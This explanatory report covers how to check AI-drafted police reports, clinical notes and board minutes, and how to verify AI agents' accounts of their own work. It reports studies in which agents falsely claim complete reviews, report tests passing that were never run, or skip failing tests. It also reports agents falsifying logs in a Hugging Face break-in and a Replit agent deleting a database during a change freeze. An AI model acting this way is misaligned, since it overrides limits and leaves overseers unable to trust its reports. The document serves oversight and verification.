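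For this reason, prosecutors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, refuse to accept reports written with AI. Their memo describes an otherwise excellent report that mentioned an officer who had not been at the scene. An officer who swears that such a report is accurate will be proved wrong, and for years afterwards defence lawyers can bring up the error whenever that officer testifies.

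### What Draft One keeps

When EFF investigated Draft One in 2025, the software did not save the AI's first draft or any later version. Officers copied the text into their reports, and the draft disappeared when they closed the window. Axon's product manager for generative AI said at a public roundtable that the company designed it this way because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches". US prosecutors must give the defence certain evidence, so they may have to hand over any drafts that are stored.

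Another Axon manager compared Draft One to a word processor, since nobody expects officers to save each version of a report they type. EFF replied that a typed report has one author, whereas an AI-assisted report combines the work of two. EFF has the better argument, because the sentences an officer deletes or leaves in the AI's draft are evidence of how reliable the software is and how carefully she checked it, while deletions from her own draft show only that she reconsidered her wording.

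Axon has since changed Draft One. Its May 2026 guide describes a setting, scheduled for release in December 2025, that keeps the original AI draft for US police departments. The setting is off by default, so departments keep no drafts unless they turn it on. Axon says this gives them time to update their retention rules first. Even with the setting on, Draft One doesn't save the versions an officer edits, so the only record of the officer's changes is the difference between the AI's draft and the final report.

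A department can also lose a draft after saving it. One option deletes each draft along with the recordings behind it, and Axon warns departments that keep reports longer than recordings not to use it. If a department redacts a report's narrative while partly sealing a case, the system deletes the whole draft unless someone has downloaded it.

Reports that AI helped to write have become easier to find. In 2025 the police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they could not list theirs. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 from about four months, but only because each contained a disclosure that staff could search for. The current guide describes a usage report covering every officer in a department. Axon (2026) also introduced a single page for viewing and exporting all the events in its audit trails.

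These logs can reveal attempts to get around the rules. By default, Draft One won't write about felonies or incidents that led to an arrest, although departments can lift both restrictions. The officer enters the charge and arrest details, so she could change her answers to get a draft. The log records each request with those answers, and an auditor can look for a refusal followed by a second request with different details. But Axon's logs won't show whether an officer pasted her notes into an ordinary chatbot.

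### California's law

California's governor signed SB 524 on 10 October 2025, according to GovBuddy's *SB 524* (2025). The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Law on Law Enforcement Agencies and Artificial Intelligence (SB 524)*. The state's public defenders sponsored the bill, and police chiefs opposed it.

The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 524*, requires every police agency to have a policy on AI-assisted reports. Under that policy, the report must name each AI program used and state that AI wrote all or part of it, and the officer must sign to confirm that she has reviewed it and that its facts are true. The agency must keep the first AI draft and an audit trail for as long as it keeps the final report. Companies that supply the AI may not sell the police data they process, but they may use it to make their systems more accurate.

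| Provision | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The report discloses the use of AI and names the program | Whether the officer disclosed that she used AI | Which sentences the AI wrote |
| The agency keeps the first AI draft | Whether a sentence was already in that draft | Whether the sentence is true, and whether the AI took it from the officer's notes |
| The audit trail names the user and any footage | Who had the AI write the report, and from which recordings | What happened, if the recordings no longer exist |
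| The officer signs to verify the facts | Who vouched for the report | Whether she compared it with the recording |
| A draft is not the officer's statement | Whether a sentence she deleted counts as her own earlier account | Whether she missed other errors |

Suppose the officer's final report says the customer agreed he had gone for the guard, and he denies it in court. The first draft would show whether the AI wrote that sentence or the officer added it while editing. Without the draft, an officer whose testimony contradicts her report could claim that "the AI wrote that", as EFF warns, and nobody could easily prove otherwise. The draft can also protect an honest officer from the suspicion that she made up a confession.

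Only the recording can show whether the customer agreed to anything. SB 524 requires the audit trail to identify the footage but doesn't require the agency to keep it. If the agency deletes the recording under its ordinary retention rules, the trail will refer to a file that no longer exists.

The rule that a draft is not the officer's statement applies when the officer deletes something the AI wrote. If the AI writes that the customer threatened the guard and the officer deletes this, a lawyer can't present the deleted sentence as something the officer once said.

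The law has gaps. It defines a first draft as the initial text that AI alone produced. If an officer rejects that draft and bases her report on a second one, a literal reading requires the agency to keep only the first. The law doesn't mention the notes she gave the AI. It covers systems that work from camera recordings or an officer's dictation, so it may not apply to someone who types notes into a general chatbot. It also sets no penalty for violations and doesn't specify whether judges should exclude a report that breaks the rules.

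An agency can close some of these gaps by keeping every AI draft, the officer's notes and the footage for as long as it keeps the report. In California, an agency that uses Draft One has to turn on draft retention or save the drafts some other way. To check whether officers comply, a supervisor can pick ten AI-assisted reports at random, see whether each report has a disclosure, signature, first draft and audit trail, and then watch the footage.

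Utah was the first state to legislate. According to EFF, its law, SB 180, requires a disclaimer on AI-assisted reports and makes officers certify that they have checked them for accuracy. EFF says California's law goes further. Utah's two requirements roughly match the first and fourth rows of the table. A court can learn from them that AI helped write the report and who vouched for it, but they don't preserve the text that would show what the officer changed. At the end of 2025, EFF expected many more states to regulate or ban AI-written reports in 2026, so a department elsewhere should check its state's current law.

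### Whether the tools save time or improve reports

The main argument for AI drafts is that they save time. In one survey, 62% of officers spent more than two hours a day on reports. Axon and its competitor Truleo claim that AI can cut this time by 80% to 90%. An 80% cut would save 96 minutes a day for an officer who spends two hours on reports.

The only randomised trial found no measurable difference in the time officers took to write reports, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 524* (2025). Ian Adams and colleagues published that trial in October 2024, so it doesn't rule out savings from newer software. The committee attributes the result to officers still having to review and edit the draft. An officer who saves 15 minutes of typing but watches a 20-minute recording to check the draft loses five minutes. Even so, the Federation of American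 Scientists estimates that saving each officer a few tens of minutes a week would be worthwhile for many departments.

Supporters also expect the reports to be more complete, because a recording contains remarks that an officer would forget by the end of a shift. This is plausible for speech but not for silent actions. An Oklahoma City detective also argued that everything in an AI-written report "was heard", but the invented refusal of medical help shows that this is wrong. The best test of completeness is to compare reports with the original material. Boulder police have tried checking AI-drafted reports against video each month, and Oklahoma City police have tried comparing them with reports that officers wrote.

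The Open University's *Findings from an evaluation of the pilot application of AI* describes a trial at Hertfordshire Constabulary in England, in which software turned the audio of video interviews with victims of domestic abuse into witness statements. The statements were less readable than the average statement written by an officer. The evaluation covered the first version of the software, so later versions may produce more readable statements.

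Critics argue that AI drafts can do harm even if the average draft is good. Ferguson points out that most US criminal cases are misdemeanours, in which the police report may determine the charge, whether the accused stays in jail before trial, and the sentence. Draft One's default restrictions exclude felonies and arrests, which reduces the harm a single error can do. But they also steer the software towards minor cases, where a lawyer is less likely to study the video. Random checks against the recordings are therefore most useful in minor cases.

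Disclosure also depends on police departments, which may not want it. Ferguson cites an investigative news report that police in Lafayette and in Fort Collins, Colorado, had deliberately turned off Draft One's default disclosures. Some police chiefs didn't know which of their reports AI had drafted, because officers had pasted in the text and presented it as their own.

### Disputes over AI material in England

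In June 2026 Derbyshire Police announced a criminal investigation into whether an officer had perverted the course of justice by using AI "to create evidential material in a number of cases" (Police Professional, *Officer under criminal investigation over alleged AI-generated evidence*, 2026). The Crown Prosecution Service confirmed that it was working with the force and contacting defence lawyers and courts (Henrys, *Police officer being investigated ‘for using AI to create evidential material’*).

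By late August, a detective was accused of telling a chatbot to write case paperwork in ways meant to influence charging decisions. Several rape convictions were under review, but nobody had been charged, according to Police Professional's *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* (2026). The head of the national centre for AI in policing had told forces in England and Wales to pause some uses of AI, including preparing statements for court.

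A disclosure rule does little against deliberate deception. If the allegation is true, investigators would need the chatbot's saved conversations, the victims' and witnesses' original words, and logs that the detective could not edit.

AI errors in police documents can also have consequences outside court. West Midlands Police gave Birmingham's safety advisory group a report that cited a football match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham, and the group barred Maccabi's supporters from a match against Aston Villa in November 2025. The West Ham match never took place, and Microsoft's Copilot had generated the false reference to it. A fixture list would have exposed the error before the decision, without any record of how the report was produced.

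A court can face the same difficulty when a person writes the first draft and AI rewrites it. In *Godwin v Godwin* (April 2026), the High Court in London considered statements that a defendant and his former wife had prepared with ChatGPT. They said they had written the statements themselves and used ChatGPT only for grammar, spelling and presentation. But Reed Smith's *(A)I believe that the facts stated in this witness statement are true* reports that the original drafts were missing and that the court questioned whether the statements were in the witnesses' own words. If the witnesses had saved their original drafts before using ChatGPT, the court could have compared the two versions.

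The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil courts in England and Wales, has consulted on rules for AI in court documents. In its response, the Bar Council warned that AI-assisted statements may contain conclusions that witnesses would not have reached themselves. The Law Society wanted interim guidance confirming that nobody should use AI to produce witness statements, according to CMS, a law firm.

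### Clinical notes and board minutes

AI note-takers in clinics work much like Draft One. The software records the appointment and drafts a note, which the clinician corrects and signs. The recording is the original record, so if the hospital deletes it after the clinician signs, only the note is left. If the clinician sees a rash but doesn't mention it, the software will miss it, just as Draft One would miss the customer's bleeding lip.

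The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection heard about an AI-written note that described an HIV-positive patient as an intravenous drug user after the patient mentioned pine needles in the yard. Anyone who replayed the recording would notice the mistake at once, but a doctor who read only the note would find the statement medically plausible. Unlike a defendant, a patient usually has no lawyer looking for errors, and the mistake could affect treatment for years. The time savings are modest here too, with doctors saving between five and 20 minutes a day in a study the committee cites.

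One anecdote does not give an error rate. The earlier evidence that human review removes most serious errors came from notes made with speech recognition, and software that composes a narrative can make different mistakes. A hospital should measure its own rate. Before deleting the recordings, it can pick notes at random and have a clinician compare each signed note with its recording. The clinician should count false statements and omissions separately, because a note can have few of one and many of the other. Checking the unedited drafts as well would show how many errors the signing clinicians caught.

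Several people can correct an AI's draft of board minutes. The company secretary usually edits it, and the directors approve it at their next meeting. But that meeting may be weeks later, when the directors have read the AI's version and forgotten some of the discussion. They may also check only the parts about themselves. The UK's Companies Act 2006 requires a company to keep its board minutes for at least ten years. Under the Act, minutes that the chair has authenticated are evidence of what happened at the meeting, so an AI's mistake can become part of that evidence if nobody corrects it.

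A typical mistake would be to record a suggestion as a decision. The secretary can prevent this by reading out the exact wording of each decision before the vote and writing it down by hand, along with the names of any directors who object. These notes can serve as the decision record described earlier. The company should keep the recording at least until the board has approved the minutes.

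## Checking an AI agent's report of its own work

Someone who gives a job to an AI agent usually does something else until it finishes, so the agent's closing message may be the only account of the work that anyone reads. By contrast, an officer who corrects an AI-drafted report was at the scene, and a company secretary who edits AI-written minutes sat through the meeting.

An agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act. The model writes a command, such as one to open a file, and the software carries it out and adds the result to the text the model is working from. The model then writes its next command, and this repeats until it writes a final message to the user. Most research on these final messages concerns agents that write code, but agents can also sort files, fill in spreadsheets and send emails.

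Users often complain that agents misreport their work. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, searched 163,487 Reddit posts and found 6,623 complaints about how an agent had handled a task. In 679 of them (10.3%), the agent had misreported its own actions. This share doesn't show how often agents misreport, because people complain only about problems they notice. When 73 experienced users each rated five of 23 kinds of failure, the kinds they rated most serious tended to be those they rated hardest to notice.

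### The three records an agent leaves

Suppose the care-home company asks an agent to read 40 supplier contracts and enter each one's renewal date in a register. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) distinguishes three records that such a job leaves.

| Record | Who produces it | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Stated plan | The agent, before or during the work | "I'll open each contract and find the renewal clause" |
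| Execution log | The surrounding software, as each action occurs | 14:02, opened the laundry contract; 14:03, filled in row 12 |
| Self-report | The agent, at the end | "I reviewed all 40 contracts and updated the register" |

The agent writes both the plan and the self-report, so a match between them is no evidence that it did the work. The execution log is the only record the agent doesn't write, so the company has to check it to find out whether the agent opened all 40 contracts.

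### Reviews that skipped files

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, compared agents' self-reports with their logs. Their test, OverclaimBench, has five jobs in which an agent reviews between 100 and 519 files and writes a short brief. The jobs include a security audit of a billing service and a check of 240 mathematical proofs. In the instructions, the researchers asked the agents to report how they had scoped the review and put no pressure on them to hide anything.

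Twelve models did each job 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the jobs, which left 1,140 runs. A file counted as "touched" if the agent received at least one line that appeared in no other file. Even by this lenient standard, the agents missed at least one file in 774 runs (67.9%).

An AI judge compared the reports from those 774 runs with the lists of untouched files. In 409 runs the agent falsely claimed a complete review, and in 213 it did not mention that its review was incomplete. The reports were therefore misleading in 80.4% of these incomplete runs. The share ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 touched a single proof but claimed to have read all 240 in full.

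The agent's claims of completeness were unreliable in the test. Even if it had claimed a complete review in all 366 runs that touched every file, only 366 of 775 such claims (47%) would have been true.

Some of the misleading reports contained no false statement. GPT-5.6-terra reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of a payments service, but had never opened 85 of them. The statement was true, because software can list and compile files without showing their text to the model. Readers should be wary of verbs such as "covered", "evaluated" and "cross-checked", because an agent can use them without claiming to have read anything.

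Smyth and colleagues had also planted one to four defects in each set of files, similar to the seeded errors described earlier. The table shows how many the agents missed.

| Coverage and report | Runs | Planted defects missed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | 32.4 |
| Falsely claimed a complete review | 409 | 58.2 |
| Left the gap unmentioned | 213 | 42.0 |
| Admitted the gap | 152 | 76.8 |

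Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that touched every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed defects at the highest rate, partly because many of them were reviewing proofs, where defects were hard to find. Because the comparison combines easy and hard jobs, it doesn't isolate the effect of skipping files. Admitting a gap is still useful, since the reader can then have someone fill it.

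A log can prove that an agent skipped a file, but not that it examined one properly. In 17.8% of the runs in which the agent touched every file, it saw less than half of the lines. Even when the agent had seen all the evidence for a defect, it left the defect out of its report about one time in six. Some models read a flawed proof, restated the flawed step in its correct form, and then approved the proof.

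In a further 1,200 runs with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited subagents, which are extra agents to which the main agent assigns parts of the job. Reviews were incomplete in 342 of 600 runs without subagents and 195 of 600 with them. The share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports was higher with subagents, at 93.8% compared with 80.7%, which Smyth and colleagues take as evidence that subagents don't make reports more honest. But the total matters more to a user, and misleading reports fell from 46% of all runs to about 31% when subagents were required.

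These rates should not be applied to everyday tasks. Smyth and colleagues made the jobs long because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and refined them mainly by trying them on Claude Opus. The AI judge gave the same verdict all eight times on 91.1% of the incomplete runs, which shows that it was consistent but not that it was right.

### What reports of ordinary work leave out

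Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analysed SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. In the 5,115 sessions with a usable log and self-report, they matched each claim in the agent's report to an action in the log. On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the logged actions.

This figure is less alarming than it sounds, because the method matched each claim to at most one action. The typical session had 59 actions and the typical report made four claims, so those claims could account for no more than 7% of the actions, however honest the agent was. Readers also don't want a report that lists every file the agent opened. The figure mainly shows that a self-report can't replace the log when someone needs to know how the agent reached its result.

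A short report is also a poor warning sign. In sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, the share of actions missing from the report was only 1.6 percentage points higher than in other sessions.

The more an agent departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than the log (correlation 0.55). Part of this correlation follows from the definitions. If an agent carries out every planned step in order, any sequence of steps its report shares with the plan is also in the log, so the report can't resemble the plan more closely than it resembles the log. The result is still a reason not to check a report against the plan. Agents dropped an average of 27.7% of their planned steps, and a user who remembers approving the plan may find a report that follows it especially convincing.

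Individual examples are more worrying than the averages. One agent reported "All tests pass", but its log contained only searches through the test files. Another reported that it had created a pull request (a proposal to add changes to a project), but its log contained no such action. About a third of the claims described outcomes like these rather than actions. To check an outcome, a reader has to find the step that tested it, not just the step meant to produce it.

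### How many reports contain an unfaithful claim

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, measured how often coding agents' reports in SWE-chat contain claims that the records don't support. They drew 500 sessions at random, took at most one report from each and kept 435 that described work on a task. One researcher compared each report's claims with the conversation and log before it, and another verified the results. They called a claim "unfaithful" if the records contradicted it or established less than it asserted.

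Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more. The researchers could not settle every claim, so the true share may be higher.

To find out what kinds of claims go wrong, Yang and colleagues used a separate set of 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. The agent had overstated its success in 69.3% of them. Users can challenge only the errors they notice, so the mix of errors may be different in the 435 reports.

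Many of these claims accompanied real work. In one case, an agent merged some changes, ran 225 tests, which all passed, and reported "Done". But it had uploaded the result to the wrong copy of the project, so the pull request the user wanted updated had not changed. Another agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" when the health check had tested the previous version. In both cases, the passing checks would have reassured a reader even though they did not test what the agent claimed.

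After a user challenged a claim, sorting out the problem took an average of 4.3 more user messages and 12.7 minutes of recorded computer time. The medians were three messages and 5.6 minutes, so a few long cases raised the averages. These figures exclude unfaithful claims that nobody noticed, which may have had much greater consequences.

The two SWE-chat studies analyse the same collection of sessions, so they don't independently confirm each other. All the sessions come from public projects whose developers agreed to have their work recorded, and 82.9% used a single tool, Anthropic's Claude Code. The accuracy of agents' reports may differ in private companies.

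### Whether the agent meant to deceive

An agent can score badly on any of these measures without intending to deceive. Smyth and colleagues compared what agents said they had read with what they had actually read, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich counted actions that reports left out, and Yang and colleagues looked for claims that went beyond the evidence. An agent that lost track of which files it had opened would score as badly as one that lied about them.

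Training may explain this. If the people or software grading an agent see only its final message, a confident claim to have finished may score higher than an admission that some work is missing. This resembles the earlier argument that models learn to guess from tests. OpenAI attributed false claims by o3, one of its 2025 models, to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. To reduce the problem in GPT-5, a later model, it included impossible tasks in training and rewarded admissions of failure. In OverclaimBench, the GPT-5.6 models that followed still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete runs. Smyth and colleagues did not test whether training caused this.

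Some agents seem to act against their users deliberately. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI systems, documented 44 such incidents in May 2026, including fabricated results. But someone deciding whether to accept an agent's work doesn't need to determine its motive, because the same check exposes both mistakes and lies.

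### Five checks on a finished job

The finance manager at the care-home company wants to know which of the 40 contracts renew automatically before April, so he can cancel any the company no longer needs. The agent then reports that it reviewed all 40 contracts, entered their renewal dates in the register, found five that renew before April and changed no contract files.

He should have decided what would prove completion before the agent started. Here, each of the 40 rows should give a renewal date and the contract page where it appears. If he waits until he has read the report, he may accept whatever proof it contains. The developer whose agent uploaded its work to the wrong place could have defined completion as "the pull request shows the new changes and no conflicts". Checking the pull request would then have shown that the agent's "Done" was false.

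Next, he inspects the resulting state by opening the register. All 40 rows have a date and a page number, so the job looks finished. This check would catch an empty or half-filled register, but it can't show where the dates came from.

He then checks the agent's claim to have reviewed all 40 contracts against the log. A simple program marks each assigned file whose text reached the agent, and it finds 31. File names alone don't count, because an agent can list a folder without opening anything in it. He also has to check any subagents' logs, which some systems store separately, and any searches that displayed text from inside a contract. Neither accounts for the missing nine, so the claim is false.

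The log also shows that the agent opened last year's register, which is probably where the other nine dates came from. The manager opens those nine contracts and finds that the company has renegotiated two of them since then. One now renews in February, so at least six contracts renew before April, not five.

Checking a few rows of the register would probably have missed this. With two wrong rows among 40, the chance that a random sample of five includes neither is

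$$\frac{35\times34}{40\times39}\approx 76\%$$

The comparison with the log identifies all nine unread contracts at once, without the manager having to read the other 31.

He still doesn't know whether the agent read those 31 carefully. His decision depends on having a complete list of contracts that renew before April, so he checks the list himself. He can find most of the relevant clauses without the agent by searching the text of all 40 contracts for "renew" and "extend", then read those passages. In software, the equivalent is to rerun the tests on the exact version that people will use.

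A test must check the same thing the agent claims. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that tested a plugin (an add-on to a program) with a simulated version of the program, and then assured the user that the plugin would start normally. The plugin froze as soon as the user tried it in the real program. The agent also shouldn't be able to edit the test. One user in the Reddit posts asked an agent to make failing tests pass, and the agent marked them to be skipped instead.

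Finally, he checks claims that something was not done, such as the agent's statement that it did not change any contract files. A single log entry can show that an action took place, but ruling one out requires checking the whole log. Even the whole log may not be enough, because an entry might record that the agent ran a script without listing every file the script changed. Software can compare the 40 files with a backup in seconds to show whether any of them changed.

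If a long report contains dozens of such claims, he can check a random sample. As with references, finding no problems in the sample doesn't rule out a few among the rest, so any claim that affects the decision is worth checking individually.

He can now give the agent the names of the nine files it skipped, ask for the page that supports each date, and run the comparison again. Asking "Did you really read them all?" would only produce another self-report.

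None of these studies tested the five checks as a procedure. In research cited by Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, participants found agents' logs cumbersome to check, and a display designed to help them find errors improved their confidence more than their accuracy. A program that compares two lists of files avoids some of that difficulty because nobody has to read the whole log.

### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

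All of this assumes that the log is genuine. Smyth and colleagues note that investigators of a July 2026 break-in by OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, found clear evidence of falsified records of the agents' actions in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts. Logs must therefore be kept where agents cannot tamper with them.

The software that writes the log should run under an account that the agent can't use, and send each entry to separate storage as the action occurs. Hash chains and a copy held by someone else, both described earlier for decision records, can reveal later changes. Before relying on the log, the company can have a technician try to change a test entry using only the agent's permissions. If the technician succeeds, the log is not an independent record.

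### Letting another AI check the report

A log with thousands of entries is too long for most people to read, so one option is to have another AI compare it with the report. Two of the studies measured how well this works, and their results were very different.

Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It splits a report into claims and compares each with the log, looking for the kinds of error the researchers had found in the 339 admitted claims. They compared it with GPT-6 Astra given the same material and simply asked to find unfaithful claims. The test covered 2,356 claims from 409 of the reports they had already labelled.

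Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used an AI adjudicator to decide whether a log supported claims that their matching rules could not resolve. To test it, they had a person judge 99 of those claims without seeing the adjudicator's verdicts. The adjudicator accepted 66, and the person accepted 36.

| Checker | Unsupported claims caught | Supported claims wrongly rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 421 of 484 (87%) | 42 of 1,872 (2%) | 3.1 |
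| GPT-6 Astra with a simple request | 289 of 484 (60%) | 78 of 1,872 (4%) | 2.0 |
| Adjudicator | 26 of 63 (41%) | 7 of 36 (19%) | 0.6 |

The counts in the first two rows are calculated from the published percentages. The last column gives the measure of discrimination used earlier for people. On these figures, the adjudicator let through more than half of the claims that the person considered unsupported. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore drew no conclusions from its verdicts on whether individual claims were true.

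The headline figure for FaithDetector is a "macro-F1" of 93.06%. An F1 score combines two percentages, the share of a checker's alarms that are correct (its precision, *P*) and the share of errors it catches (its recall, *R*):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

FaithDetector's F1 is 88.91% for unfaithful claims (90.93% precision, 86.98% recall) and 97.21% for faithful claims. Macro-F1 is the average of the two, and it makes FaithDetector look better at catching errors than it is, because most of the claims were faithful and easier to get right. For someone who relies on FaithDetector to catch errors, recall on unfaithful claims is the more useful figure, and it means that about one unfaithful claim in eight gets through.

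The table can't show how much better FaithDetector is than the adjudicator. The adjudicator received only claims that simple matching had failed to settle, which were probably harder, and the comparison relies on one person's judgement. FaithDetector's score may also be too high. It covers only claims the researchers had identified and could settle, and they acknowledge that their labels may share errors with the detector.

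False alarms will also make up a larger share of the alarms if agents become more accurate. About 21% of the claims in the test were unfaithful. If only 5% were, 1,000 claims would contain 50 unfaithful ones. FaithDetector would catch about 43 of them and wrongly flag about 21 others, so a third of its alarms would be false. One false alarm in the test concerned a file that an installation command normally creates. FaithDetector flagged the claim because the agent had not checked afterwards that the file existed.

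Unlike the agents in these two tests, those in the Hugging Face break-in were trying to hide what they had done. Hindustan Times' *Over 700 AI agents exchanged thousands of messages in Hugging Face hack* reports that the outside investigators came from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, because they did not have time to read all the records themselves. They found it unreliable for the work. They did not notice it lying, but were not confident that they would have detected a lie.

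METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, described the AI analysis as "very credulous" in The Indian Express article *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. The analysis was often swayed by the reasoning of the agents it was examining. This suggests giving an AI checker the commands and their results without the agent's commentary, though nobody in these studies tested whether that helps. The checker should also come from a different company from the agent's, since related models tend to share errors.

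Ordinary software can do part of the job more reliably. A program can check which of 40 files reached the agent, and a well-written explanation won't change the result. An AI checker can then handle questions that need interpretation, such as whether a test with a simulated program supports a claim about the real one. It should point to the log entry behind each verdict so that a person can open it. To measure how much the AI checker misses, the organisation can add known false claims to some reports, as with the seeded errors used to test human reviewers.

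### Why an agent's explanation is not testimony

In July 2025 an AI agent made by Replit, a company that sells coding tools, deleted the live database of a project belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin after he had ordered a freeze on changes. Fortune (2025) reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the database and called this unacceptable.

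Lemkin asked whether he could restore the data. In posts reproduced by LatestLY, he wrote that Replit had told him this was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. But he did restore the data, and according to Fortune, he concluded that the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the available options.

He also asked the agent why it had deleted the database. It replied, among other things, that it had "panicked instead of thinking", and when asked, it rated the damage 95 out of 100, according to Tom's Hardware. These replies are weak evidence of what went wrong.

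A human witness remembers an event and can be punished for lying about it. An agent asked to explain itself generates new text from the conversation so far, which may include the user's accusation. If the conversation still contains the log entries, the agent may describe its actions correctly. But if the agent says it panicked, no log entry could confirm that. People often explain their mistakes by saying they panicked, so an agent is likely to say the same to an angry user, whether or not anything like panic happened inside the model.

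An agent's admission of fault is not conclusive either, because models tend to agree with their users. Yang and colleagues took 395 claims that agents had admitted were wrong or had corrected after a challenge, and compared each with the records. In 56 cases the records did not establish the relevant facts, so the researchers excluded those claims from their analysis of error types.

An agent's explanation can still suggest where to look. If the agent blames a particular command, a technician can find that command in the log and see what it did. If the agent reports that data is lost, the technician can copy the system and try to restore the data on the copy. Lemkin ran the rollback and found that it worked.
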